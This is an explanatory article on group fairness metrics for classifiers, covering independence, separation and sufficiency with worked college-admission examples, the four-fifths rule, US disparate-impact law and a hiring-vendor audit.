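# Group fairness metrics for classifiers: error-rate gaps, precision gaps, independence, separation and sufficiency

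## What the metrics count: groups, outcomes and predictions

Group fairness metrics measure how differently a classifier treats groups of people, such as women and men. A classifier is a program or rule that assigns each case to a class. In the simplest setting, it makes a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay, a defendant will reoffend or an applicant will suit a job. Computing the metrics takes at most three facts about each person: their group, the classifier's prediction and the recorded outcome. The metrics don't depend on how the classifier reached its prediction. They differ in which people they count, so a classifier can have identical results for two groups on one metric and very different results on another.

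Many of the metrics come from educational and employment testing. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by institutions that receive federal money, and researchers began to ask how to tell whether a test was unfair. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces their answers. In 1971 Thorndike proposed that the number of people admitted, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in every group. The same year, Darlington rewrote the competing definitions as correlations between group, test score and later performance. He proved that two of them could hold together only if the test predicted perfectly or performance was uncorrelated with group. In 1973 Cole considered only the people who would succeed and required that the same share of them be admitted in every group. Linn described, without endorsing it,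 the condition that the same share of those admitted should succeed in every group. In 1976 Petersen and Novick paired each of these conditions with its counterpart for people who would fail or are rejected. The work then largely stopped, and Cole wrote in 2001 that some thirty years of research had supplied no analysis to "unequivocally indicate fairness or unfairness". *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how the debate resumed in 2016 with a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for US courts. That year, computer scientists republished Cole's condition as equality of opportunity.

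### Labels, scores and predictions

Suppose a college wants to admit applicants who will complete its training course. Each applicant has a label, Y, which is the recorded outcome that a prediction is scored against. Y = 1 if the applicant would complete the course, and Y = 0 otherwise. The example assumes that every applicant has a correct label. This is rarely true in practice, because a real college never learns how the people it turned away would have done.

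The value 1 marks the outcome the classifier is trying to predict, which may be good or bad. In a court, it may stand for a new offence. A yes from the classifier then hurts the person, and a mistaken yes is the error that harms them most. In the college example, 1 means that the applicant would finish, so the most harmful error for an applicant is a mistaken no.

Most classifiers first compute a score, a number that expresses how likely the label is to be 1. A threshold turns the score into a prediction. With a threshold of 0.5, an applicant with a score of 0.7 gets a 1 and an applicant with a score of 0.4 gets a 0. A person with a prediction of 1 counts as "selected". Raising the threshold can only shrink the selected group, and it removes both applicants who would have finished and those who would not.

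In the example, every selected applicant gets a place. In practice, places are often limited, so who gets one also depends on how the candidates are ranked. A rate computed on predictions therefore describes how people are treated only to the extent that decisions follow the predictions. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) examined ten large language models on two allocation tasks. Common bias metrics based on the models' predictions, either average performance gaps or distances between distributions, did not reliably capture disparities in who received the resource.

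The college's applicants fall into two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose label is 1. It is 50% in group A and 20% in group B, so 500 people in A would complete the course and 200 in B. The base rate depends only on the applicants' labels, so it is the same for every classifier.

### Four cells and five rates

Label and prediction each take two values, which makes four kinds of case. The table that counts them is the confusion matrix.

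| | Label 1 (would complete) | Label 0 (would not complete) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Not selected | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

"Positive" and "negative" refer to the prediction, and "true" and "false" refer to whether the prediction matches the label. A false negative is thus an applicant whom the classifier turned down but who would have finished.

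Five rates follow from the four counts. In the notation below, Ŷ is the prediction and the vertical bar means "among people with".

| Rate | Calculation | As a probability | People in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | P(Ŷ = 1) | everyone in the group |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 1) | those who would complete |
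| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 0) | those who would not complete |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | P(Y = 1 \| Ŷ = 1) | those selected |
| False omission rate (FOR) | FN / (FN + TN) | P(Y = 1 \| Ŷ = 0) | those not selected |

Some authors write "recall" or "sensitivity" for the TPR, and "positive predictive value" (PPV) for precision. Only the selection rate can do without labels.

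Now let three classifiers judge the same 2,000 applicants.

| Classifier | Group | TP | FP | FN | TN | Selection rate | TPR | FPR | Precision | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | B | 160 | 160 | 40 | 640 | 32% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 2 | A | 480 | 120 | 20 | 380 | 60% | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 2 | B | 160 | 40 | 40 | 760 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
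| 3 | A | 360 | 40 | 140 | 460 | 40% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 3 | B | 180 | 220 | 20 | 580 | 40% | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

Classifier 1 has the same TPR and the same FPR in both groups. Classifier 2 has equal precision and equal FOR, and Classifier 3 selects 40% of each group. Every other rate in the table differs between A and B.

The same false positives can give different rates depending on the denominator. Classifier 1 selects 160 people from group B who would not complete the course. They are a fifth of the 800 people in B who would not complete it, so the FPR is 0.20. They are also half of the 320 people the classifier selected from B, so precision is 0.50. An applicant who would not finish can use the FPR to see how likely they are to get a place anyway, while the college can use precision to see what share of the people it admits will finish. In group A, 500 people would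 not complete the course and 500 were selected, so the 100 false positives are a fifth of each.

The rates also constrain one another. Within a group,

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

precision = base rate × TPR / selection rate

For group B under Classifier 1, the first line gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and the second gives 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50, as in the table. A group's base rate, TPR and FPR together determine the other three rates.

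Accuracy, the share of all predictions that match the label, is not on the list because it combines the two kinds of error. Classifier 1 is correct for 80% of the people in each group. A classifier that rejected all 1,000 applicants in group B would also be correct for 80% of them, but its TPR for that group would be zero.

A gap is the difference between two groups in one of these rates. Under Classifier 1, the precision gap is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and the TPR gap is 0. Many authors report only the absolute value. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for models that read retinal images, defines its gaps this way and calls them descriptive diagnostics rather than estimates of causal unfairness. An absolute gap doesn't show which group has the lower rate, so the sign is worth keeping when the direction matters.

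### Extrinsic and intrinsic metrics

All five rates are the raw material of extrinsic metrics, which measure bias in a model's outputs on a task. Intrinsic metrics measure bias in a model's internal representations, the vectors of numbers into which a language model turns words and sentences. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, split the extrinsic side again, according to whether a metric needs labels, and arrive at three kinds:

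- Extrinsic performance metrics compare outputs with labels. Gaps in TPR, FPR and precision belong here.
- Extrinsic prediction metrics use outputs alone. One example is the difference between the probabilities that a language model gives to "he is an engineer" and "she is an engineer"; a gap in selection rates is another.
- Intrinsic metrics use the internal vectors and no task at all.

Their case for extrinsic measurement rests on a hypothetical program that filters CVs. If its TPR is higher for men than for women, the program selects qualified men at a higher rate than qualified women. The gap in TPR therefore corresponds to a specific harm, being passed over for a job, and to the group that suffers it, qualified women.

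The best-known intrinsic metric is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares two sets of target words, such as words about careers and words about family, using two sets of attribute words, such as male and female names. Each target word's score is its average cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) to the male names minus its average similarity to the female names. The effect size is the difference between the career words' scores and the family words' scores, divided by the standard deviation. A large value means that career words lie closer to male names. It is unclear how this affects job applications, because a CV filter that uses these vectors also learns from its own training data and applies its own threshold, and WEAT measures neither. Even so, about a third of the 36 papers that Orgad and Belinkov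 reviewed reported only intrinsic metrics.

An intrinsic metric could still be an easy way to predict extrinsic ones if it rose and fell with them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this on hundreds of models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They raised or lowered the bias in word vectors, trained a system on each version, and compared WEAT with the system's gaps in recall and precision. The tasks were hate-speech detection in English and Spanish, and coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) in English only. On coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gaps for one of the two word-vector algorithms and none for the other. Elsewhere there was mostly no correlation, and a few correlations were negative.

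Mismatched word lists may explain part of the failure. A re-analysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), computed WEAT on words from the extrinsic test sets and found moderate to high correlations for coreference, but little or none for hate speech. Even for coreference, vectors with a WEAT score of zero had a performance difference of around 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

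The choice of data matters just as much for newer models. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained the language model RoBERTa to predict occupations from short biographies (the Bias in Bios dataset), once on the original data and again on several versions meant to reduce gender bias. Their intrinsic metric, compression, measures how easily a small second classifier can predict a person's gender from the model's vectors. They compared it with nine extrinsic metrics. For the sufficiency measure, which captures how much the labels differ between women and men with the same prediction, r² was 0.567, meaning that a linear fit on compression accounted for about 57% of the variation in that measure. When Orgad and Belinkov repeated the comparison but measured compression on a different dataset, the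 coreference sentences of Winobias, r² fell to 0.025.

The higher figure was the best of the nine, which ranged down to 0.046. It was measured after the researchers had frozen the language model and retrained only its last layer, the classifier, on the original biased data. Before that retraining, r² was 0.202. Some of the debiasing had changed little beyond the last layer, so the outputs looked fairer while the vectors underneath still carried gender, and retraining let gender affect the outputs again. An intrinsic metric can therefore be useful as a warning that a fix is shallow. Compression still can't replace counting errors, because nobody can tell whether its predictions are accurate for a new task without running the extrinsic evaluation at least once.

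Recent experiments on large language models have not settled the matter, and their "intrinsic" metrics usually measure responses to prompts rather than the models' internal vectors. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested the link by changing the models rather than by measuring correlations. They retrained three models to give "women" and "men" nearly equal probability as answers to questions such as who has difficulty repaying a loan, then fine-tuned the models as classifiers on three datasets about income, employment and credit. Fairness metrics improved in 23 of 27 comparisons, but the sizes of the changes were less impressive. In Llama-3.1, the probability gap fell from 0.560 to 0.059, while the selection-rate gap fell only from 0.308 to 0.303 on the income data and more than doubled on the small credit dataset. In Orgad and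 Belinkov's scheme, the probability gap is itself an extrinsic prediction metric, so the study provides little evidence about internal vectors.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, had eight current models guess social status from Chilean surnames, then score applications that were identical except for the surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated the probability of high status 62 points higher (out of 100) for elite surnames than for common ones, but scored the two sets of applications almost the same. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.201 (p = 0.633). A sample of eight models cannot rule out a fairly strong relationship, but the Gemini result alone shows that a model can strongly associate surnames with status without that association affecting its decisions.

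The result of a bias audit can depend on which outputs it measures. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten extrinsic audits of occupational gender bias on ten frontier models. Eight audits detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 (p = 0.83), although a test on so few models could have missed weak agreement. The models mostly favoured women when forced to choose between candidates but kept to male stereotypes when they wrote freely, so even the direction of the bias depended on the task.

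## Independence: equal selection rates

Independence requires a classifier to select the same share of every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B)

In the college example, only Classifier 3 meets this condition. Many authors call the condition demographic parity or statistical parity. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide from the open-source software library Fairlearn, gives "disparate impact" as another name, but that is also the name of a legal doctrine with different requirements.

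For a score, independence requires more. The share of people who score at or above t must be the same in both groups for every threshold t:

P(score ≥ t | group A) = P(score ≥ t | group B) for all t

Equal selection rates at one threshold do not guarantee equal rates at other thresholds. Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 people and that 400 in each group score at least 0.5, but 200 in A and 50 in B score at least 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 selects 40% of each group, while a threshold of 0.9 selects 20% of A and 5% of B. Equal average scores don't guarantee equal selection rates either. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, and half of the other group scores 0.1 and half 0.9, both averages are 0.5, but a threshold of 0.7 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second.

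### Differences, ratios and the four-fifths rule

Two common measures of how far a classifier is from independence are the difference between two groups' selection rates and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher. The four-fifths rule in US employment practice uses the ratio and treats a value below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. California published the rule in 1972, and federal agencies adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978.

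| Classifier | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32% | 18 points | 0.64 | fails |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 0.33 | fails |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 1.00 | passes |

To pass while still selecting 500 people from A, Classifier 1 would have to select 400 people from B instead of 320.

The difference and the ratio can give opposite impressions. Rates of 90% and 72% are 18 points apart, just like Classifier 1's, but their ratio is 0.80, which passes. Rates of 5% and 2% are only 3 points apart, but their ratio is 0.40. When selection is rare, the ratio is usually more informative, because a gap of 3 points can mean that one group is selected less than half as often as the other. But the ratio, unlike the size of the difference, depends on whether selections or rejections are counted. Selection rates of 98% and 95% have a ratio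 of 0.97, while the corresponding rejection rates are 2% and 5%, so one group is rejected two and a half times as often.

With more than two groups, Fairlearn compares the highest and lowest selection rates, whichever groups they belong to. Some versions of the rule are one-sided. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a formalisation by Feldman and colleagues that flags a gap only when the protected group has the lower rate.

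A low ratio may also be due to chance. If the college had selected 25 of 50 applicants from A and 16 of 50 from B, the ratio would again be 0.64, but a standard test for comparing two proportions would give z = 1.83, below the conventional cut-off of 1.96. With the same selection rates and 1,000 people in each group, z is 8.2. Auditors therefore often combine the ratio with a significance test.

Fairlearn calls the four-fifths rule "often misapplied". The threshold comes from US employment law and has no special standing in lending or medicine. Even in employment, an employer with a ratio above 0.80 can still face legal action, and a ratio below 0.80 does not prove illegal discrimination.

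### Careless selection and perfect prediction

Hardt and colleagues reject independence as a definition of fairness for two reasons, both credited to a 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues. One is that independence allows a classifier to accept qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. This can happen without ill intent if the developers had little training data on one of the groups.

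Classifier 3, for example, selects 400 people from each group, but its precision is 0.90 in A and 0.45 in B. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the consequences in a textbook passage that Fairlearn quotes. If a company hires diligently from one group and carelessly from the other, the second group will appear to have performed worse, and its members will acquire a bad track record because of the company's carelessness.

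Careless selection explains little of Classifier 3's low precision in B, though. Only 200 people in B would complete the course, so the highest possible precision when selecting 400 people from B is 0.50, and Classifier 3 comes close to that limit. Selecting 400 people from B at random would give a precision of about 0.20. All of these methods select 40% of B, so the selection rate does not distinguish the best possible selection from a random one.

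The other objection is that independence rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. A classifier that selected exactly the people who would complete the course would take 500 from A and 200 from B, giving a ratio of 0.40, which is worse than Classifier 1's. Hardt and colleagues argue that such a predictor can hardly be called discriminatory, since it matches what happens.

In the college example, equal selection rates lead to at least 300 errors among the 2,000 applicants, even if the college knows exactly who would finish. Suppose it selects a share s of each group, where s is between 20% and 50%. It must turn away at least 500 − 1,000s people in A who would finish and admit at least 1,000s − 200 people in B who would not. These add up to 300 for any s in that range, and the total is higher outside it. The college's accuracy therefore cannot exceed 85%.

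### When equal rates make sense

Both objections depend on knowing the labels. The college can check independence without them, on the day it sends out its letters. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks use the measure. When labels exist but reflect past prejudice, a metric that doesn't use them also avoids repeating their errors.

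Bargh and colleagues nevertheless want auditors to examine base rates before relying on equal selection rates. In their hypothetical example, a bank shortlists mortgage applicants from two groups. Of the 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 would repay on time, and of the 2,000 young workers, 200 would. The bank shortlists 30% of each group, so it satisfies independence. But in both groups it shortlists 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, which is no better than choosing at random. Bargh and colleagues show that when base rates differ, a classifier can have equal selection rates, equal TPRs and equal FPRs only if it performs no better than random selection.

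A second defence of independence applies when the labels are accurate but the difference in base rates is itself unjust. Suppose that only 20% of group B would complete the course because their schools were worse. A perfect classifier would carry that disadvantage into college admissions. Equal selection rates would prevent this, but the college would misjudge 300 applicants as a result. Equal selection rates also would not make up for the worse schooling. Under Classifier 3, 220 of the 400 people admitted from B would fail to finish unless the college gave them more support.

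Sometimes equal shares are simply the goal. If a city gives away places on a beginners' swimming course, no applicant is more qualified than another and there is no label to predict, so a large difference in selection rates would need explaining. Fairlearn warns that demographic parity may not be a meaningful measure of fairness where none of these conditions holds.

### Comparing people who are alike in a relevant respect

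Overall selection rates can differ because the groups applied for different things. Conditional independence takes account of this by comparing only people who are alike in some stated, legitimate respect D, such as the department they applied to:

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A, D = d) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B, D = d) for every d

The best-known case is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men were more likely than women to get in overall, but according to Fairlearn, only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, and six showed a bias against men. Women had tended to apply to the departments that were harder to get into. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within the subgroups.

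Deciding what counts as legitimate is difficult. If a university gives few places to the departments that women prefer, comparing applicants within departments cannot detect any unfairness in that allocation. If an employer compares only applicants who meet a height requirement that the job doesn't need, the comparison hides the effect of the requirement. Dwork and colleagues wanted a finer comparison, in which similar individuals would have similar chances of each outcome, but Hardt and colleagues point out that a suitable measure of similarity is hard to find.

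Finer comparisons also leave fewer people in each cell. And when an auditor tests many cells, some will look biased by chance. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about four of 85 departments even if none were biased.

### Disparate impact in US law

US employment law uses selection rates to decide which practices need a justification. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even if no one intended the harm. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can respond by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less disparity. The Supreme Court established this doctrine, known as disparate impact, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971.

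The doctrine therefore does not require independence. An employer whose test perfectly predicted job performance might still have a ratio of 0.40, but it would have a strong defence, so the objection about perfect prediction is much weaker against the law than against independence as a definition of fairness. Employers also cannot simply force the rates to match. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a fire department refused to promote white firefighters because it feared a disparate-impact suit from black and Hispanic candidates, who had failed the tests at higher rates. The Supreme Court ruled that the refusal was itself illegal discrimination.

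Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the doctrine. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to stop bringing disparate-impact cases and to remove the theory from their regulations. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel on the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. The opinion was that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. On the department's reading, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose, while a claimant must show that the specific practice directly caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal outcomes.

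In July 2026, the Education Department also stopped treating school policies as discriminatory based on their effects alone, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August, Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.

The doctrine remains part of the law, however. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm's briefing for employers, notes that the June opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation. Private claims and state-law claims also survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

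The EEOC is close to withdrawing its support for the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. In October 2026 the White House was reviewing a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's regulatory agenda had projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to an article in the National Law Review. The EEOC's summary says the proposal would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines.

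The Justice Department believes that obliging employers to justify a test because of a disparity alone pushes them towards hiring by race. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends this obligation in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that any screening device must by law measure what the job requires, and that this is one of the few existing checks on automated hiring. How much evidence each side must produce matters a great deal, because rejected applicants rarely have the data they would need to challenge a hiring model.

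### Hiring audits and the effect of pooling

New York City regulates hiring algorithms directly, through Local Law 144 of 2021. Its bias audits use impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the law and its guidance. Employers have discretion over whether the law applies to them, which has limited its effect. The city's guidance also lets a vendor give an auditor data from many employers, and its worked example appears to pool the data before calculating the ratios.

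Merging can hide a disparity that exists in every job. Suppose that a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse and a bank:

| Job | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Bank | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.13 |

Group B has a lower selection rate than group A in both jobs and fails the four-fifths rule in each. In the merged data its rate is higher than group A's, because most of its members applied to the warehouse, which selects a larger share of applicants. Pooling hides a gap here, whereas at Berkeley it produced one that mostly vanished within departments. Disparities in opposite directions can also cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers'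 plain-language summary, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs.

To find out whether this happens in practice, Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. Applicants who score above 0.5 are recommended, and the others are likely to be rejected before a human looks at their application.

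In the pooled data, the tool recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest ratio to the White rate is 0.90, for Black applicants, which is well above the threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result, also from pooled data.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because the federal guidelines apply to individual jobs. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant. They corrected for the number of tests to limit the share of false alarms among the positions they flagged.

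| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Same, without the correction for multiple tests | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Applications sent to the flagged positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The last three rows use the corrected results. Stanford HAI's summary gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications.

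Even grouping the jobs by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. In computer and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, just above the 0.80 threshold, although 16.7% of the individual positions showed adverse impact after the correction. The grouped ratios fell below 0.80 only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.646 for Black applicants and 0.790 for Asian applicants. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position separately, and note that this may contradict New York's guidance.

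Selection rates also don't show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. When two employers each select half of a group, both reject a quarter of the group if their decisions are unrelated, but half if they reject the same people. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected from each position's rejection rate if the decisions were unrelated. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been unrelated.

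The study covers a single vendor, and about 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues think the missing data make their figures too low, because some positions had too few applicants of known race to test. They had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the work, and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. The ratios are therefore good evidence of unequal selection within particular jobs, but they cannot show whether equally capable applicants had unequal chances.

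## Separation: gaps in true and false positive rates

Separation compares the groups only among people who have the same label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1

The two sides are TPRs when y = 1 and FPRs when y = 0. A yes-or-no classifier therefore satisfies separation exactly when its TPR and FPR gaps are both zero. A three-class classifier has six rates to match instead of two. Hardt and colleagues call separation "equalized odds".

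In the college example, only Classifier 1 meets it. Its selection rates still differ, but that difference comes entirely from the base rates.

### Which harm each gap tracks

When selection is a benefit, a TPR gap means that the classifier rejects qualified people in one group more often than in the other. Classifier 2 rejects 4% of the people in A who would finish and 20% of those in B. Its FPR gap means that 24% of the people in A who would not finish get a place, compared with 5% of those in B. This gap benefits some applicants in A, but it harms applicants in B only if places are scarce.

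For this reason Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires equal TPRs and ignores FPRs. In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, while the chances of people who would default may differ widely. For example, a college could admit 90% of the people in each group who would finish, but 10% of those in A who would not finish and 75% of those in B. Its TPR gap would be zero, although it would admit 600 people from B who would not finish.

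When selection is a penalty, as when a court tries to predict new offences, the two gaps swap roles. An FPR gap means the classifier wrongly flags people in one group more often, and equal FPR alone is the condition that protects people who would not have reoffended. A TPR gap means the classifier misses more of one group's future offenders, which mainly affects their victims. An auditor who checked only TPRs because "equal opportunity" sounds like the right standard would miss a gap in how often defendants are wrongly flagged.

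The COMPAS dispute involved both gaps. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) recounts that Angwin and colleagues accused the program of overestimating risk more often for African-American defendants and underestimating it more often for white defendants.

Sometimes both errors hurt the person being classified. In disease screening, a missed case delays treatment and a false alarm can lead to a needless biopsy, so a one-sided condition would leave out one of these harms. One-sided conditions also depend on which outcome is coded as 1, while full separation does not. Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 turns the TPR gap into the FPR gap with its sign reversed.

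### The case for separation

Separation avoids both of Hardt and colleagues' objections to independence. A perfect predictor satisfies it, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group. Careless selection in only one group violates it, because that group's TPR falls, its FPR rises, or both. Separation also becomes easier to achieve as predictions improve, so improving accuracy does not work against fairness.

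They also argue that equal opportunity shifts the burden of poor prediction from the people being classified to the decision maker. Suppose a lender has little data on a small group and can barely tell which of its members would repay. The most profitable policy may be to reject nearly all of them, including most of those who would have repaid. These applicants go without loans and can do nothing about it. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve the same share of good borrowers in this group as in any other. Since it cannot reliably identify them, it will also lend to many people who default. The lender now bears the loss, which it can reduce by collecting better data.

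Full separation strengthens the incentive. The lender is not allowed to use its better accuracy on the majority, so poor predictions for even a tiny group reduce its profit on everyone.

This argument assumes that the lender stays in the market, that better data are available at a tolerable price, and that the labels are worth predicting. Hardt and colleagues present the rates as a way to find problems that need closer investigation, and do not treat the presence or absence of a gap as proof of whether a classifier is fair.

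### Separation for scores, and balance

A score satisfies separation if, among people with the same label, it has the same distribution in every group. Any single threshold then gives every group the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold falls. Separation requires the groups' curves to coincide and each threshold to correspond to the same point on both. Curves can coincide even when the thresholds don't match. If group B's scores follow the same pattern as group A's but are all 0.1 lower, the two curves are identical, yet a shared threshold of 0.5 gives group B a lower TPR and FPR. A threshold of 0.4 for group B would remove both gaps.

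Kleinberg and colleagues use a weaker requirement called balance. Balance for the positive class means that people with label 1 have the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class means the same for people with label 0. In their view, if people with label 0 score higher on average in one group than in another, the higher scores are undeserved.

Equal average scores do not guarantee equal error rates or equal selection rates. Balance and separation are the same only if the score takes two values, as a yes-or-no prediction does.

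### Adjusting a classifier to meet the condition

Hardt and colleagues devised a way to adjust an existing classifier without retraining it. The adjustment uses only each person's group and original prediction or score, plus statistics on how these relate to the label.

1. Plot each group as a point, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. Group A is at (0.24, 0.96) and group B at (0.05, 0.80). Separation requires the two points to coincide, and equal opportunity requires them to be at the same height.
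2. Find the points that each group could reach. The college can turn some of a group's yeses into noes at random, and some of its noes into yeses. Rejecting everyone gives (0, 0), accepting everyone gives (1, 1), and reversing every prediction gives (0.76, 0.04) for A and (0.95, 0.20) for B. Mixtures of these policies and the original one fill a four-sided region for each group.
3. Take the overlap of the two regions, which contains every point that both groups can reach, and choose the point with the lowest total cost. If both kinds of mistake count equally, that point is (0.208, 0.833), where the line from (0, 0) to A's original point crosses the line from B's original point to (1, 1).
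4. Translate the point back into a policy. In group A, each person with a yes keeps it with a probability of 87%. In group B, everyone with a yes keeps it, and one in six of the others gets a place by lottery.

For equal opportunity, the college looks for the pair of points with equal true positive rates that gives the fewest expected mistakes. The two adjustments give the following expected numbers of mistakes among the 2,000 applicants.

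| Version of Classifier 2 | TPR, A | TPR, B | FPR, A | FPR, B | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 220 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 280 |
| Separation | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 388 |

Enforcing separation denies about 63 people in A a place on a course they would have completed. Group B gets about 133 extra places, but only seven go to people who would finish. Precision in B drops from 0.80 to 0.50 while precision in A stays at 0.80, which illustrates the conflict between separation and sufficiency.

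The equal-opportunity version makes fewer mistakes but is arguably worse in spirit. It withdraws 100 places at random from group A, 80 of them from people who would finish, and nobody in B gains anything. The procedure minimises mistakes, and here lowering A's TPR to B's level adds fewer mistakes than raising B's. The college would raise B's TPR to A's level instead only if it considered rejecting someone who would finish to be more than about 5.6 times as bad as admitting someone who would not.

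A score allows a less crude adjustment than drawing lots, because the college can raise a group's threshold and remove the applicants with the lowest scores. Each group's reachable region then lies between its ROC curve, with any dents filled in, and the diagonal that represents random selection. The upper edge of the regions' overlap is the lowest of the groups' curves at each FPR. One threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity, but it achieves separation only where the curves cross. Elsewhere, a group with a higher curve needs two thresholds, and the college accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and decides at random in between.

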